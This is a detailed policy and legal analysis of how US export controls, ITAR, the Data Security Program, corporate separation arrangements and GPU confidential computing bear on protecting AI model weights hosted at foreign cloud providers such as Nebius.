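If someone has had several nationalities, the deemed export rule counts the most recent citizenship or permanent residency. A Russian citizen who later becomes a permanent resident of the Netherlands is treated as Dutch. The rule does not apply to naturalized Americans or US permanent residents, according to BIS's *Deemed exports*. The University of Washington's *Deemed Export Rule* also lists people protected under a section of immigration law as exempt, including refugees and people granted asylum.

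BIS has been lenient with cloud providers. It long advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). In a 2011 opinion, it also advised that a provider does not make a deemed export when its foreign administrators monitor a customer's files, because the provider is not the exporter. That opinion is older than the current definitions, which date from 2016, so relying on it today would be risky.

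### When encrypted storage abroad is not an export

A developer can store a controlled file abroad without exporting it if the file meets four conditions:

- It is unclassified.
- It has end-to-end encryption.
- The encryption meets a US government standard, known as FIPS 140-2, or is at least as effective.
- The developer does not intentionally store it in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China or Russia.

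End-to-end encryption means that a file stays encrypted from the sender's own systems to the recipient's, and that no third party gets the means to decrypt it. The sender and recipient can be the same company, so an American developer could keep an encrypted backup in Finland and the keys in the United States. Even if foreign engineers at the Finnish site copied the encrypted file, there would be no export.

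This exclusion covers backups but not running a model on an ordinary GPU abroad, because the provider can access the decrypted weights. If the provider manages the keys, the developer loses the exclusion even for storage, because a third party can decrypt the file. It is unclear whether decrypting the weights inside confidential-computing hardware would preserve the exclusion.

Anyone who shares a password or key knowing that it will lead to an unauthorized release needs the same permission as for sharing the file itself. A developer that gave a foreign support agent its administrator login during an outage could break this rule if the machine held controlled technology.

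### Foreign engineers at a provider abroad

A deemed reexport occurs when someone outside the United States releases controlled American technology to a person from a third country, such as when a Dutch company shows it to a Russian employee in Amsterdam. A provider like Nebius would often have to deal with this rule if the United States placed export controls on model weights.

The regulations give such a company several ways to avoid a separate license for the employee. Under one of them, a company that is allowed to have the technology can release it to a regular employee whose only nationalities are those of certain close allies, if the release happens in one of those countries or in the United States. A Dutch engineer who is also a Russian national would not qualify under this provision.

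For other employees, the company can screen for "substantive contacts" with countries under a US arms embargo. These include regular travel there, a home or salary there, business relationships, and recent or continuing contact with the country's nationals. The company also needs a nondisclosure agreement, a written security plan and screening records that BIS can inspect. Under BIS rules, nationality alone does not bar an employee, but BIS presumes that an employee with substantive contacts is a risk unless it decides otherwise.

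This test comes closer than a citizenship rule to measuring how much pressure a state could put on someone. But taken literally, "continuing contact" would include an engineer's weekly call to his mother in St. Petersburg, so many of the engineers who left Yandex could fail the test.

### The rise and fall of the control on weights

BIS created the first export control on model weights in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which also set worldwide limits on advanced chips. The control, numbered 4E091, covered models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> mathematical operations, which would take ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips roughly nine or ten months.

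Developers did not need a license for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They also did not need one for a closed model trained with less computing than it would take to match the best open model, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The license requirement would therefore have covered fewer closed models as open ones improved.

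A closed model built on an open one was still controlled if the company's own training exceeded 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations or 25% of the total, whichever was higher. For an open model trained with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the 25% threshold would be higher, and the company would reach it after adding about 6.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

The control required a license for exports to every country. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, BIS would normally approve exports to a group of close allies and to companies headquartered there, and normally refuse the rest. The group included the Netherlands and Finland but not Estonia or Israel. Because Nebius has its headquarters in Amsterdam, BIS would probably have approved exports even to its Estonian site in Hüüru. The test would not have depended on where Nebius's founder and engineers came from.

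The control generally did not apply to deemed exports. A company could have shown the weights to a Chinese engineer in California without a license, but would have needed one to send a copy to an American engineer in Serbia. A companion rule extended the control to foreign developers by covering weights trained abroad on controlled American chips, including later fine-tuned versions.

The Trump administration announced on May 13, 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule. A BIS official told enforcement staff to ignore it, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. But BIS left the text in the regulations for another 18 months:

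- In February 2026, BIS sent a replacement to the White House for review, then withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).
- In May, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, decided that the instruction not to enforce the rule was itself a rule that BIS should have sent to Congress. Pillsbury concluded that the original rule was still legally in effect and that companies should keep checking their exports of weights against it.
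- On November 19, BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule through its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

The November rule deletes both 4E091 and the companion rule on weights trained abroad, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms. It adds controls on chips but none on weights. The public can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027, and BIS could still change it.

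### Whether closed weights are controlled now

As of December 2026, the United States does not control closed model weights as a category. An American developer can normally upload its best model to a provider in Finland, Estonia or Israel without an export license, and the provider can normally let its foreign engineers administer the machines.

Unlisted American technology can still need a license if it goes to an embargoed country, to a company on a government blacklist such as BIS's Entity List, or for uses such as weapons of mass destruction. Weights could also count as a listed technology if they contained it, for example if a company trained a model on secret chip-making designs and the model could reproduce them. BIS appears to have published no decision on such a case.

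In September 2025, BIS extended the restrictions on blacklisted companies to any foreign business at least half owned by such companies. Less than two months later, during trade talks with China, it suspended the change until November 10, 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). While the change is in force, a developer could need a license to upload even ordinary weights to a provider that is at least half owned by a blacklisted company.

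Supporters of a control on weights can argue that it would let the government see where the most capable models go and refuse the riskiest destinations. The current rules leave that decision to developers, who may be short of GPUs and inclined to accept risks the government would not. But a license requirement only regulates transfers that a company makes openly, so it would not stop a spy with administrator rights from stealing the weights. 4E091 would also have let foreign engineers in the United States see them.

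### Defense models

The State Department controls weapons and information about them under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). A model could fall under these rules if a company builds it for a listed weapon, or if its weights contain controlled technical data about one. The end of 4E091 did not change this.

ITAR is stricter about nationality than the commercial rules. Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains that a release counts as an export to every country where the recipient has ever held citizenship or is now a permanent resident. An Israeli engineer who held Russian citizenship before emigrating as a child is therefore both Israeli and Russian under ITAR, but only Israeli under the commercial rules. The State Department normally refuses licenses for Russia and China.

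ITAR has a similar exclusion for encrypted data. According to the eCFR, it requires end-to-end encryption at least as strong as the common AES-128 standard, and it does not apply if the company intentionally sends the data to anyone in a banned country or stores it there. The exclusion would not cover a defense model running on an ordinary GPU cloud, for the same reason as under the commercial rules.

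### The Data Security Program

The Justice Department's Data Security Program restricts foreign access to large collections of sensitive data about Americans. The department published the program's rule, *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), in the Federal Register, and most of it took effect that April. The rule named six countries of concern: China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela.

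The program restricts dealings with "covered persons". These include companies based in a country of concern, or at least half owned by that country or by other covered persons. Foreign individuals are covered if they mainly live in a country of concern, or work for its government or for a covered company, according to Pearl Cohen's *DOJ's New Data Security Program Explained*. Citizenship alone does not make anyone a covered person, but the department can also name people and companies individually.

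The rule generally applies only above certain amounts of data. *DOJ's Data Security Program*, by Greenberg Traurig, lists these thresholds, which include health or financial data on 10,000 Americans, fingerprints or other biometric data on 1,000, and certain personal identifiers on 100,000. Some government-related data, such as precise location data from listed sensitive sites, has no minimum.

The department bans selling such data to covered persons. It allows three other kinds of agreement with them, but only if the American party follows government security requirements, as CustomsMobile's *Authorization to conduct restricted transactions* sets out:

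- A vendor agreement, for example when an American hospital rents GPUs from a provider that is half owned by a Chinese company.
- An employment agreement, for example when an American provider hires an administrator who lives in Shanghai.
- An investment agreement, for example when a Russian fund buys a stake in an American provider. The rule excludes some passive stakes.

"Access" under the Data Security Program is much broader than "release" in export law. It includes the ability to read, copy or decrypt data, according to *Data Security Program Cheat Sheet*, so an administrator's rights count even if the administrator never uses them. Encryption can mean that no export takes place under the export rules, but under the Data Security Program it can help a company meet the security requirements while the agreement stays restricted, as an official example reproduced by CustomsMobile shows.

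The restrictions apply when an American person or company makes an agreement with a covered person, so they may not cover a foreign provider's own hiring. For example, an American developer might rent machines from Nebius, which is not a covered company based on public information about its ownership. If Nebius hired an engineer in Moscow, the engineer would be a covered person, but the engineer's contract would be with Nebius. The developer would probably not break the rule unless it had arranged the hiring or used Nebius to get around the restrictions. Nebius reports that it has no employees in Russia, but this program does not require that.

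### When weights could count as personal data

Model weights are not one of the program's data categories, so a provider that holds only weights is normally outside the rule, however valuable the model is.

Training data can bring the same machines under the rule. A company that trains a medical model on the records of 50,000 American patients usually copies those records to the provider's storage. An administrator who can reach the weights can probably reach the records too. The company could delete the records when training ends, but it would also have to search checkpoints, logs and backups for copies.

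Models can also memorize parts of their training data, and researchers have extracted names, addresses and long passages of text from several of them. In one of the rule's examples, a company breaks the rule by knowingly selling covered persons access to a chatbot that can reproduce the bulk health data it was trained on. By the same reasoning, giving a covered person the chatbot's weights could amount to giving them the data. A developer would have to test how many people's records the model can reproduce, because the threshold is 10,000 people. No court appears to have ruled on whether weights alone can count as the data.

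### Four engineers with the same access

Suppose an American developer keeps unclassified weights on servers in the United States, and four of the provider's engineers have the same administrator rights. The provider is not a covered company. One of the four engineers is Chinese and has a work visa. Each engineer opens the decrypted weights from where they live.

| Engineer | Ordinary closed weights now | Weights containing listed technology | Defense model under ITAR | Data Security Program, with bulk personal data on the servers |
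|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian citizen in Amsterdam | Export to the Netherlands; normally no license | Rules for the Netherlands and Russia both apply, unless screening removes the second | License needed and normally refused, because Russia counts | Not a covered person |
| Chinese citizen in California | Normally no license | Deemed export to China; often needs a license | License needed and normally refused | Not a covered person, because anyone in the United States counts as a US person |
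| Israeli citizen in Tel Aviv | Export to Israel; normally no license | Depends on the technology's controls for Israel | License needed; past citizenships count too | Not a covered person |
| US citizen in Serbia | Export to Serbia; normally no license | Depends on the technology's controls for Serbia | Export to Serbia, though an exemption can cover Americans working abroad | Not a covered person |

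None of the four normally needs a license to administer ordinary closed weights, and none is a covered person. A developer worried about any of them therefore has to rely on its contract and the provider's internal controls.

Small changes in the facts can change the results. If the Chinese engineer became a US permanent resident, opening the file would no longer be a deemed export under either set of export rules, but China would have the same power over the engineer's relatives in Shanghai. If the Russian engineer moved back to Moscow, the engineer would immediately become a covered person.

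The program is more lenient toward Americans abroad. A German engineer who lives in Beijing is a covered person, while an American engineer who lives there generally is not, although the Chinese police could detain either. Export law partly addresses this difference, because the American's login from Beijing would send the file to China, but that requires a license only if the weights are controlled.

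### Rules on remote use of chips

The November 2026 rule restricts who may use advanced chips over the internet. A supplier needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a foreign data center that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule also covers customers whose ultimate parent company is based in one of those countries.

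BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around limits on chip shipments. The rule doesn't restrict the nationality of a provider's engineers or require the provider to protect its customers' files. A Chinese company that stole a model could also run it on other chips, or on a rented cluster below the threshold.

The rule's main effect on hosted weights is indirect. Suppliers must ask foreign data centers for records of who owns or controls their customers, and must treat a refusal as a warning sign to resolve before shipping, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule also covers customers that train or provide models for restricted companies, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A provider may therefore want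 to know what its customers' models do and who uses them. Contracts and billing records are usually enough to establish this, and a developer should resist any suggestion that compliance requires the provider to open the developer's files.

WilmerHale doubts whether BIS has the legal power to regulate remote computing in this way. BIS had earlier supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would expand its powers over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. The bill would not put weights back on the control list even if it passed. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities. That proposal, too, concerned customers, so it would not have limited what a provider's own staff could access.

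### Hiring by citizenship

American employment law often forbids providers from giving privileged access only to US citizens. The Immigration and Nationality Act bars employers with at least four workers from using citizenship status to reject US citizens, refugees, people granted asylum or most people who recently became permanent residents. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act separately bars employers with at least 15 workers from discriminating by national origin, which includes rejecting an American because her parents came from China.

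Employers may require citizenship when a law, a regulation, an executive order or a government contract demands it. A cloud company that works for the Defense Department can therefore follow the department's rules on who handles its data. A private customer's contract does not qualify, so a provider could break the law by agreeing to an AI developer's request to staff a cluster with US citizens only.

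Export rules rarely justify such a policy either. They treat refugees, people granted asylum and permanent residents like citizens. In 2023, the Justice Department sued SpaceX, alleging that it had discouraged refugees and people granted asylum from applying by wrongly claiming that export law let it hire only citizens and permanent residents. The department dropped the case in 2025. General Motors paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle claims that its export checks had demanded unnecessary documents from permanent residents.

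Someone on a work visa, like the Chinese engineer in the table, has less protection. An employer can generally refuse to hire visa holders, but Title VII prohibits it from hiring German visa holders and rejecting Chinese ones because of their national origin. If a file needs an export license, the employer can deny the engineer access to it until the license is granted. Ordinary weights need no license, so export law gives the employer no reason to deny the engineer access to them.

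Nebius must also follow Dutch law, which bans employment discrimination by nationality, with limited exceptions. In 2012 the Dutch Supreme Court struck down a government rule that barred Iranians from certain nuclear courses and sites, even though the government had introduced it to implement United Nations sanctions. A Dutch provider would therefore struggle to defend a blanket ban on Russian citizens. It could more easily defend a rule that nobody may use administrator rights from Russia, because that rule depends on location rather than nationality.

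## National subsidiaries, proxy boards and other corporate separations

A Dutch provider that can't legally refuse to hire Russian citizens could put its American machines in a separate American company and give its Dutch staff no access to them. The provider would still own the company and take its profits, but other people would run it. The United States has long used such separations to let foreign-owned contractors do classified work. Whether a separation would protect hosted weights depends on who can give the subsidiary orders, who writes its software, and who can install updates on its machines.

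### The American instruments for classified work

Foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) is the US government's term for foreign power, direct or indirect, over a company's decisions that could endanger classified work. The definition in the eCFR's *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)* also covers harm to the performance of a classified contract. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), the Pentagon agency that supervises contractors' security, uses the five instruments described in its *Mitigation Agreements* to contain FOCI. The table lists them from mildest to strictest.

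| Instrument | Foreign stake | Who chooses the directors | What the parent or investor may see | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | Too small to elect a director | The shareholders, as before | Ordinary investor information | The company's board and DCSA |
| Security control agreement | A minority stake with a right to a seat | The investor names an inside director, and DCSA approves outside directors | Business matters, but nothing classified without authorization | A security committee of cleared directors, and DCSA |
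| Special security agreement | A majority or effective control | The parent has one or two inside directors, and DCSA approves three outside directors | Business matters, but nothing classified or export-controlled without authorization | The same |
| Proxy agreement | A majority or effective control | Three proxy holders approved by DCSA | Mainly what it needs to decide on a few major transactions | A committee without anyone from the parent, and DCSA |
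| Voting trust | A majority or effective control | Three trustees approved by DCSA | The same as under a proxy agreement | The same as under a proxy agreement |

If a British investor owned 10% of a contractor and couldn't appoint a director, a board resolution would be suitable. In the resolution, the board formally acknowledges the investor and denies it access to classified or controlled information, according to the Department of Energy's *FOCI Mitigation Agreement Definitions*. If a Danish company owned 25% and could appoint a director, the contractor would need a security control agreement. Under that agreement, outside directors, who are cleared US citizens with no ties to the investor, balance the investor's representative on the board.

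Under a special security agreement, outside directors must outnumber the foreign parent's directors, according to slides from NDIA, a defense industry association. The parent keeps its rights as owner and a say in the business, but the subsidiary may need a special government decision before it can access the most sensitive information, such as top secret files.

A proxy agreement takes away most of the parent's power. Three US citizens vote the parent's shares and choose the other directors. They must live in the United States, hold security clearances and have never worked with either company. They need the parent's approval only to sell most of the company's assets, pledge its shares, merge or reorganize it, dissolve it, or file for bankruptcy. The subsidiary must be able to operate as a viable business without the parent. It faces no extra limits on classified work. A voting trust works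 almost the same way, except that the trustees also receive legal title to the shares.

Under the three strictest instruments, a communications plan covers emails, phone calls and video meetings with the parent. DCSA reviews compliance every year, and the agreement expires after five years. The outside directors, proxy holders or trustees must enforce the agreement among the company's employees, according to DCSA's *FOCI Roles and Responsibilities*.

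These rules address orders from the parent much more than software. They mainly restrict what the parent can learn from the subsidiary, whereas software updates go from the parent to the subsidiary. A subsidiary could therefore have an independent board and still run a program its parent wrote.

### Unclassified defense contracts

A company that does only unclassified work for the Pentagon normally needs none of these instruments. The Department of Defense's *Mitigating Risks Related to Foreign Ownership, Control, or Influence* (2026), a rule proposed in May, would extend FOCI reviews to unclassified contracts and subcontracts above $5 million. According to the law firm Venable (2026), the department argues that foreign adversaries have exploited the lack of such reviews to obtain sensitive information and technology. Pillsbury reports that the change would affect more than 37,000 entities,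 nearly 20 times as many as the current rules do.

The rule was still a proposal in November 2026, according to Bradley Arant Boult Cummings' *Unclassified Defense Contractors*. Contractors would have to disclose their foreign ties before winning a contract, and report within three business days any change that might put them under foreign influence. DCSA would recommend safeguards, and the Pentagon office responsible for the contract would decide whether to require them. Contractors would generally have 90 days to put them in place, although copying a large model can take minutes.

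The proposal generally exempts commercial services, which probably include standard GPU rental, but a senior official could override the exemption because of a national security risk. Contract lawyers and industry groups have complained that the exemption is unclear, according to Law360's *DOD Urged To Clarify Foreign Owner Rule For Contract Bidders*. Neither the current rules nor the proposal would cover a private AI developer that rents machines from Nebius for its own business.

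### SecNumCloud and "sovereign" clouds in Europe

France restricts who may own a cloud provider, rather than appointing people to separate the provider from a foreign owner. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, runs SecNumCloud, a security standard for clouds that handle sensitive data. Version 3.2 of the standard, *Prestataires de services d’informatique en nuage (SecNumCloud)* (2022), added protection against non-European law.

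A provider can't qualify for SecNumCloud if its head office is outside the EU or if it depends on non-European capital, according to the French provider Cloud Temple's *SecNumCloud 3.2 repository*. A single non-European company may hold at most 24% of the provider's capital or votes, and all such companies together at most 39%. The standard also aims to keep hosting, support and administration in Europe, according to the certification body LSTI's *SecNumCloud, one of Europe's most demanding security standards*. A qualification lasts three years, as a decision by ANSSI (2025) shows.

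Nebius would meet the head-office requirement, but most of its shares trade on Nasdaq. Companies outside the EU may well hold more than 39% of its capital, so Nebius could fail the ownership test because of its American investors. Checking ownership would not show whether any of its engineers had family in Russia.

American companies have responded to European concerns in two ways. One is to keep ownership but run a separate European service, as Amazon has done. In January 2026 it opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Germany, which it runs through German companies with staff who live in the EU. The service has its own identity and billing systems, and Amazon says its European staff have a copy of the source code so they can keep it running if they lose contact with the United States. Because Amazon still owns the service, American courts could try to obtain its data through the parent company,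 a risk that Microsoft's French legal director acknowledged to the French Senate.

Google and Microsoft have instead supplied technology to clouds that French companies control. Thales, a French defense company, controls S3NS, which runs Google's software and obtained SecNumCloud qualification in December 2025. Orange and Capgemini own Bleu, which runs Microsoft's. An American court would find it harder to order these companies to copy a file, but they depend on American programmers for new features and security fixes. S3NS says it quarantines and checks Google's updates before installing them.

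BSA, a trade association for software companies, objected to the French plans in 2021. It argued that how a provider protects data matters more than where the data is, and that the restrictions would raise costs without improving security. This objection is good against rules about location alone but less convincing against limits on ownership, which address foreign orders that reach the data through a parent company.

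### TikTok's two American separations

ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, has twice tried to separate TikTok's American operations. The aim was to keep ByteDance's staff in China from accessing Americans' data or controlling the software that recommends videos. This is similar to the aim of protecting an AI developer's weights, although no weights were at stake in TikTok's case.

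The first attempt, Project Texas, left ByteDance as TikTok's owner. TikTok moved American users' data to servers run by the US company Oracle and put a new American division in charge of access. In June 2022 BuzzFeed News reported, from recordings of internal meetings, that engineers in China had repeatedly opened American users' data. That December, ByteDance admitted that employees had obtained journalists' data while looking for the source of a leak. TikTok was still building the separation then, but in January 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that managers sometimes told staff in the new division to share data with ByteDance colleagues outside official channels.

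Congress then passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok's American operations or face a ban, and forbidding an "operational relationship" between the two afterward. The structure now in force dates from January 2026, when a joint venture took over Americans' data and the recommendation algorithm. Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements* describes the design:

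- Silver Lake, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX each hold 15%. ByteDance keeps 19.9%, and other investors own the rest.
- Four of the seven directors or more must be American, since the board has an American majority. TikTok's global chief executive, Shou Chew, has a seat.
- Oracle stores the data and helps review the source code. The joint venture retrains the algorithm on American users' data, and outside experts audit its security.
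- TikTok's global business keeps e-commerce, advertising, marketing and the connections that let Americans see videos from abroad.

An MGX executive sits on the board's security committee. The arrangement was meant to keep out one state, but it has given a security role to an investor linked to another state through its founders, G42 and Mubadala.

Critics focus on the joint venture's licensing of its algorithm from ByteDance. Lawfare, a legal-analysis site, had argued that a single, complete transfer of the code would probably satisfy the law, but a continuing supply of code from ByteDance would almost certainly break it. In May, Senator Edward Markey (2026) asked TikTok which arrangement it had agreed to. TikTok does not appear to have published the license.

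TikTok's American staff still work with ByteDance teams on new features and moderation, and use ByteDance's messaging app, Lark, according to a Politico investigation summarized in menow.fr's *TikTok vendu aux Américains* (2026). The investigation presented no proof that the Chinese authorities had obtained Americans' data. The head of TikTok's American shopping business reports to ByteDance's e-commerce chief, according to etailment's *TikTok Shop* (2026), though the deal openly left shopping outside the joint venture. In *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026), investors in TikTok's competitors make the more serious allegation that ByteDance can still take data from American users. No court is known to have confirmed this.

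In July the Department of Justice (2026) sided with TikTok, concluding that the joint venture functions independently of ByteDance and has revised the algorithm and security program. On that basis, the White House budget director let federal employees use TikTok on government devices again (Vought, 2026, *Rescission of M-23-13*). The department was answering a legal question about those devices, so its opinion is weaker evidence than a published technical audit would be.

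Congress is still questioning TikTok's US joint venture. Rozen (2026), in *TikTok US chief security officer to testify before US House*, reported that its security chief, Will Farrell, would appear before a House committee. TikTok withdrew, and the committee scheduled a public roundtable with the company for December 15, 2026, according to Kommersant's *The Information*.

### Orders, software and updates compared

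Every arrangement below also leaves the subsidiary subject to the laws of the country where it operates.

| Arrangement | Who can give the company orders | Who writes its software | Who can install an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special security agreement | Its board; the parent has a voice in business but not in classified matters | The subsidiary, the parent or suppliers | Depends on who runs its systems |
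| Proxy agreement or voting trust | The proxy holders or trustees | The subsidiary, the parent or suppliers | Depends on who runs its systems |
| S3NS | Thales, as its controlling owner | Mostly Google | S3NS, after checking Google's code |
| Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud | Amazon | Amazon | European staff, using Amazon's code |
| TikTok's joint venture | Its own board, which includes TikTok's chief executive | ByteDance wrote the original algorithm; the joint venture has revised it | The joint venture, after a review with Oracle |

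### A ring-fenced subsidiary for a foreign GPU cloud

A Dutch GPU cloud that writes its own control plane could combine the strictest parts of these arrangements if it wanted American AI developers to trust its site in Missouri.

The parent company in Amsterdam would first set up an American subsidiary and give the voting rights in it to three independent US residents, who could dismiss the chief executive. If the parent were then served with an order, nobody there would have the right to tell the subsidiary's engineers to copy a file.

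Everyone with privileged access would work for the subsidiary in the United States. Keeping two engineers on duty at all hours takes 336 hours of work a week, or nine full-time people before holidays and sick leave. The team could therefore be small, but the provider would lose the savings from having engineers in other time zones cover the nights.

The subsidiary would also need its own identity system, which records who works there and what each person may do. If it used the parent's system, an administrator in Amsterdam could create an account for an invented employee in Missouri and log in as that person.

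Finally, the parent would deliver its software as source code. The subsidiary's engineers would review the code, compile it and sign the resulting program with a cryptographic key that only they hold. The servers would reject any program without that signature, so the parent could not install an update without the subsidiary's approval.

Reviewing the code would be the hardest part. If the control plane had five million lines and a careful reviewer read 200 lines an hour, the first review would take 25,000 hours, or about 14 years for one person. If the parent then changed 20,000 lines a week, keeping up would occupy two or three reviewers full-time. These numbers are illustrative, and automated tools can speed up the review, but a subsidiary with nine engineers could not handle this work without more staff.

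The subsidiary would still depend on its parent in several ways:

- The engineers who understand the software best would be in Amsterdam. In a serious outage they might dictate commands to a colleague in Missouri, which would recreate the weakness of Microsoft's digital escorts.
- If the parent designs its own servers, as Nebius does, it also supplies firmware and spare parts that the subsidiary would have to inspect.
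- The parent's engineers would need crash reports to diagnose faults, and the subsidiary would have to remove customers' data from them first.
- The parent would pay for new GPUs. It could not order the subsidiary to hand over a file, but it could refuse to fund an expansion.

A subsidiary that served only private developers would also be outside DCSA's supervision, so it would have to pay for its own audits. A developer could insist on choosing the auditor and seeing the full results.

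### Whether shared code defeats the corporate wall

Critics of corporate separation argue that an independent board is of little use if the company runs its parent's code. A Justice Department official whom Markey cites said that TikTok's systems contain an estimated two billion lines of code and that Oracle thought a review would take three years. The official also doubted that a review could establish whether the code's features would serve harmless or malicious purposes.

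Urgent updates make the problem worse. Markey imagines ByteDance hiding malicious code in a critical security fix. The joint venture would have to either install the fix immediately or leave users exposed while it checked the code. A GPU cloud would face the same choice if someone found a serious flaw in its hypervisor. In 2020, Russian intelligence hid code in software updates from the American company SolarWinds, although Russia did not own any part of the company. Up to 18,000 customers installed the updates.

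Defenders of these separations can point to foreign-owned companies that have done classified work for decades. BAE Systems, Inc., the American subsidiary of a British defense company, works on combat aircraft electronics and armored vehicles under a special security agreement. The Pentagon would probably stop giving such companies secret work if their parents routinely obtained the results.

This record is good evidence that independent directors, cleared staff and inspections can keep documents from a parent company. It is weaker evidence about a GPU cloud, because BAE's American engineers develop much of their own technology, while the subsidiary in Missouri would install its parent's software every week. Many of the foreign-owned contractors also have parents in allied countries, which have less reason to steal. Outsiders can't check how often the agreements fail, because the government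 does not routinely publish the details.

The critics' argument is also stronger for TikTok than for model weights. Code that favors certain videos does its damage inside the system and may look like an ordinary product decision, whereas code that steals weights has to send a very large file out of the data center. The subsidiary could block that transfer with another supplier's network equipment, which the parent's software can't configure. It could also test urgent fixes first on machines that hold no customer's weights. But if the parent's control plane also manages the network, the same malicious update that steals the weights could unblock the transfer.

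## Encryption and hardware isolation against the provider

A developer can try to ensure that the provider never has the model weights in readable form. If this worked completely, the nationality of the provider's owners and engineers would hardly matter. Encryption achieves this for stored files, but protecting a running model depends on special hardware and on who can physically access that hardware.

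### Where the weights must be readable

A developer can encrypt its weight files before uploading them, so that the provider can't read them while storing or moving them unless it has the key. When the provider manages the keys, encryption protects the weights from someone who steals a disk but not from the provider's staff. Many clouds offer "customer-managed" keys, which the customer can revoke, but these usually stay in the provider's system, and the provider's software does the decrypting. To keep the key from the provider, the developer has to hold it on its own machines or with another company.

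To run the model, the developer has to send the key to the rented server. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that the server decrypts the files in main memory and copies the weights to the GPU, where they must be unencrypted. On an ordinary server, the provider can read both the weights and the key in main memory, so holding the key protects the developer's weights there only while the model is not running.

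The table shows the path of the weights through a server. Hopper and Blackwell are generations of Nvidia GPUs that include the H100 and the B200, respectively.

| Place | Ordinary server | With confidential computing | Who holds the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Unreadable if the developer encrypts first | The same | The developer |
| Network into the server | Usually encrypted, but the provider can read the key in memory | Encrypted until the data is inside the isolated virtual machine | The machines at each end |
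| Main memory | Readable | Encrypted outside the processor chip | The processor |
| Link from processor to GPU | Readable | Encrypted | The GPU and its driver, for one session |
| GPU memory | Readable | In plain form, but closed to the rest of the server | Nobody, because there is no encryption |
| Links between GPUs in one server | Readable | Encrypted on Blackwell, readable on Hopper | The GPUs |

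### Isolation and attestation

Confidential computing on GPUs requires a GPU and an Intel or AMD processor that both support it. The processor runs the developer's software in a confidential virtual machine and encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a temporary key that the hypervisor never gets. The GPU's driver runs inside that virtual machine and sets up a separate key with the GPU, which they use to encrypt everything they send each other.

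The GPU also restricts the baseboard management controller, the small computer that providers use to repair servers remotely. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the controller can still read basic information about the card's health but can't reach a customer's data. The temporary keys disappear when the virtual machine closes or the GPU resets.

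The developer needs proof that a distant machine really works this way before sending it a key. Remote attestation provides that proof:

1. When the GPU starts, it checks that Nvidia signed its firmware and refuses to run any other.
2. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the software in the virtual machine and signs it. The GPU signs a report about itself, using a key derived from a secret that Nvidia put in the chip at the factory.
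3. A key server checks both signatures against the chip makers' certificates and compares the fingerprint with a list of software that the developer has approved.
4. If everything matches, the key server sends the decryption key into the protected memory. According to Nvidia, the host never sees the model in plain form.

If an engineer at the provider changed a single line of the software inside the virtual machine, the fingerprint would no longer match and the server would not get the key. The hypervisor is outside the protected area, so a malicious update to it would not expose the weights unless it exploited a flaw in the isolation.

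The developer must control the key server, or at least choose who does, because a provider that ran the server could release the keys to itself. The AI developer Cohere, for example, uses a service run by Intel to check attestation reports, according to its *Confidential Computing Primer*.

Attestation shows which software is running but not whether that software is safe. If the developer approves a virtual machine that lets the provider's support staff log in, the staff can read the weights and every check will still pass. The risk is greater with managed clusters, where the provider's software normally runs next to the developer's jobs. Virtual machines that the developer administers are a better fit, and NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* also promotes a bare-metal version for neoclouds.

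Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists CoreWeave, Firmus, IREN, Lambda, Nebius and Nscale as adopters of the technology, but not every server they rent out necessarily uses it. Developers have to ask for it and check the attestation reports themselves.

Large companies have started to rely on hardware isolation for machines they don't own. According to Nvidia, Apple is extending its Private Cloud Compute service to Google's cloud, using Nvidia's isolation mainly to protect users' requests. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic, describes a design that Irregular says is also meant to protect model weights.

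### What isolation costs

The GPU calculates almost as fast with these protections on. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) measured 99.8% of normal speed for matrix multiplication, the main operation in AI models, on a Blackwell B300. The GPU keeps this speed because it protects its own memory with access controls instead of encryption. The delays come from moving data between the CPU and the GPU, since every transfer needs encryption and some preparation.

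Software that makes many small transfers therefore slows down the most. In one of Yin and Wang's tests, a server produced 4,522 tokens a second normally and 3,550 in confidential mode, a loss of 21%. Changing one scheduling setting raised confidential-mode output to 4,104 tokens a second, which cut the loss to 9%.

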